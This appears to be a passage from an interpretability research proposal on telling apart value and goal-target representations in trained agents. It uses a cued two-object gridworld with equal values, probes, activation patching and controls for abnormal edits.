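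Let γ be 0.9. Suppose red is three moves away and pays 1, while blue is two moves away and pays 0.9. The value at the start is the same whichever object the cue selects:

$$0.9^{3} \times 1 = 0.729 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9^{2} \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

The values also stay equal as the agent moves, at 0.81 after one move and 0.9 after two. A value signal should therefore be the same on both kinds of trial until the agent reaches blue, while a target signal should differ from the start. The first move is also the same, because both routes pass through the fork. Ordinary mazes separate these variables less well. In the maze Halvagal and colleagues used, 62% of pairs of symmetric places also had the same best action.

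If red were always farther away and had the larger reward, a probe could distinguish the trials by distance or reward size. In half the trials, red should therefore be closer and have the smaller reward. The objects should also swap sides, so that heading for red does not always mean turning left. Reducing the reward to 0.5 then changes the value but not the target.

| Cues | Target | Moves to target | Reward | Value at start |
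|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Red | 3 | 1 | 0.729 |
| C or D | Blue | 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| E or F | Red | 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| G or H | Blue | 3 | 1 | 0.729 |
| I or J | Red | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3645 |
| K or L | Blue | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3645 |

Each combination has two cues so that a probe cannot succeed by recognising individual cues. The experimenter would train the probe to tell red from blue trials with cues A, C, E and G, then test it with B, D, F and H. If the probe also worked with I to L, a change in value would not have affected it. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) uses a related control in networks that operate robots. It compares moments from the same task and time step, then tests whether a probe can still rank high-value moments above low-value ones. A probe that recognised only the task or the elapsed time would fail.

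Even a successful target probe might be reading the agent's memory of the instruction. Trials where the agent makes a mistake can distinguish the two. If cue A means red but the agent goes to blue, a memory of the instruction should still indicate red, while a target signal should indicate blue. If the agent never makes mistakes, this test needs a harder version of the task.

The calculated values may also differ from the agent's own estimates. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad avoided a similar problem by measuring how much each monkey preferred one juice to the other. If the agent has a critic, the experimenter could adjust the rewards until the critic's estimates for red and blue matched.

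A search for a goal signal should include the layers that lead to the actor. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) reports that a policy performed worse with a goal representation trained to estimate value than with one trained along with the policy, even though the value estimates were reliable. A goal signal near the critic may therefore differ from the one that guides the agent's actions.

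### Changing the target but not the value

To test what the signals do, the experimenter could pause the agent at the fork on a trial with cue A and replace part of the network's activity with the same part from a trial with cue C. Both trials have the same layout and a value of 0.81 at that point. If the replaced part encodes the target, the agent should go to blue while its value estimate stays at 0.81. If the experimenter instead replaces the part that encodes value, using activity from a cue I trial, the estimate should fall to 0.405, but the agent should still go to red. Together, these results would be a double dissociation. As a control, copying either part from a trial with cue B should change neither the destination nor the estimate.

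The prediction about value applies to agents with a separate actor, but other agents choose by comparing action values directly. At the fork, such an agent might value turning towards red at 0.81 and turning towards blue at 0. Adding 0.2 to both values still leaves red higher, but raising only blue's value to 0.9 sends the agent to blue. In that agent, the action values may also serve as a target signal, so the experiment would not find two separate signals.

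The experimenter could also let the agent leave the trial at the fork for an immediate reward of 0.5. Lowering the value estimate from 0.81 to 0.405 might then make the agent leave, if it uses the estimate to decide whether to continue. The change should not make the agent go to blue. Similarly, dopamine stimulation made Berke's rats more willing to start a trial but no more likely to choose a particular side.

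### Edits outside the normal range

An edit might redirect an agent only because it produces activity that never normally occurs. Copying activity from real trials reduces this risk, especially when the trials are as similar as those with cues A and C. But the mixture of copied and original activity could still be abnormal.

*Represented but Not Used* offers indirect evidence that the form of the edit matters. On 34% to 58% of decisions in a small grid, three language models chose a worse move even though a probe of their activity identified the best one. Changing the activity along the probe's direction, by the amount the probe implied, had little effect on their choices. Copying the change in activity that normally accompanies a difference in value shifted choices more consistently, mainly in later layers. Edits of the same size in random directions, or based on shuffled data, did not reproduce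 this pattern.

That experiment did not separate value from target, because the researchers defined a move's value by the distance left to the goal. They also marked squares as blocked or free to learn how activity normally changes, so their edit may have changed which obstacles the model represented.

A single random edit is a poor control because the effects of random edits vary widely. In the Sokoban walking levels, the success rates of Bush and colleagues' random patterns had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points, depending on the layer. The choice of units also matters. In one layer of the language model that Xu and colleagues studied, zeroing the 1% of units that a pruning method ranked highest cut mathematics accuracy by 27 percentage points, though the method had not selected them for value. Schulz and Scheuber recommend checking that an altered network can still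 perform unrelated tasks, which would help detect this kind of general damage.

### Distributed and inseparable targets

A target signal spread across many units could survive an edit to any one group of them. The proposed experiment can detect this if the agent's only memory is its recurrent activity. Because the cue has disappeared by the time the agent reaches the fork, copying all of that activity from a blue trial must send the agent to blue. The experimenter can then copy the activity of fewer and fewer units. If copying half the units redirects the agent but copying any small group does not, the signal is distributed. This method works less well in a language model, because later layers can recover the original target from the prompt, which remains available.

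Some agents may have no separate signal for the target. A network could learn a rule that maps each cue and layout directly to a move, and still reach the right object every time. Testing the network on new layouts might expose such a rule, but not one that generalised well.

Amir and colleagues' theory gives another reason to expect inseparable signals. They argue that an agent's goal determines how the agent both represents and evaluates its situation. They predict, speculatively by their own account, that single brain regions encode both the representation and the evaluation, and that equally good ways of reaching a goal have more similar representations at higher levels of processing.

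If trained networks work this way, red and blue trials of equal value might produce similar activity in many later layers. Activity would still have to differ in the layers that select the turn at the fork, but a probe trained on those layers with red on the left would give the wrong answer when red was on the right.
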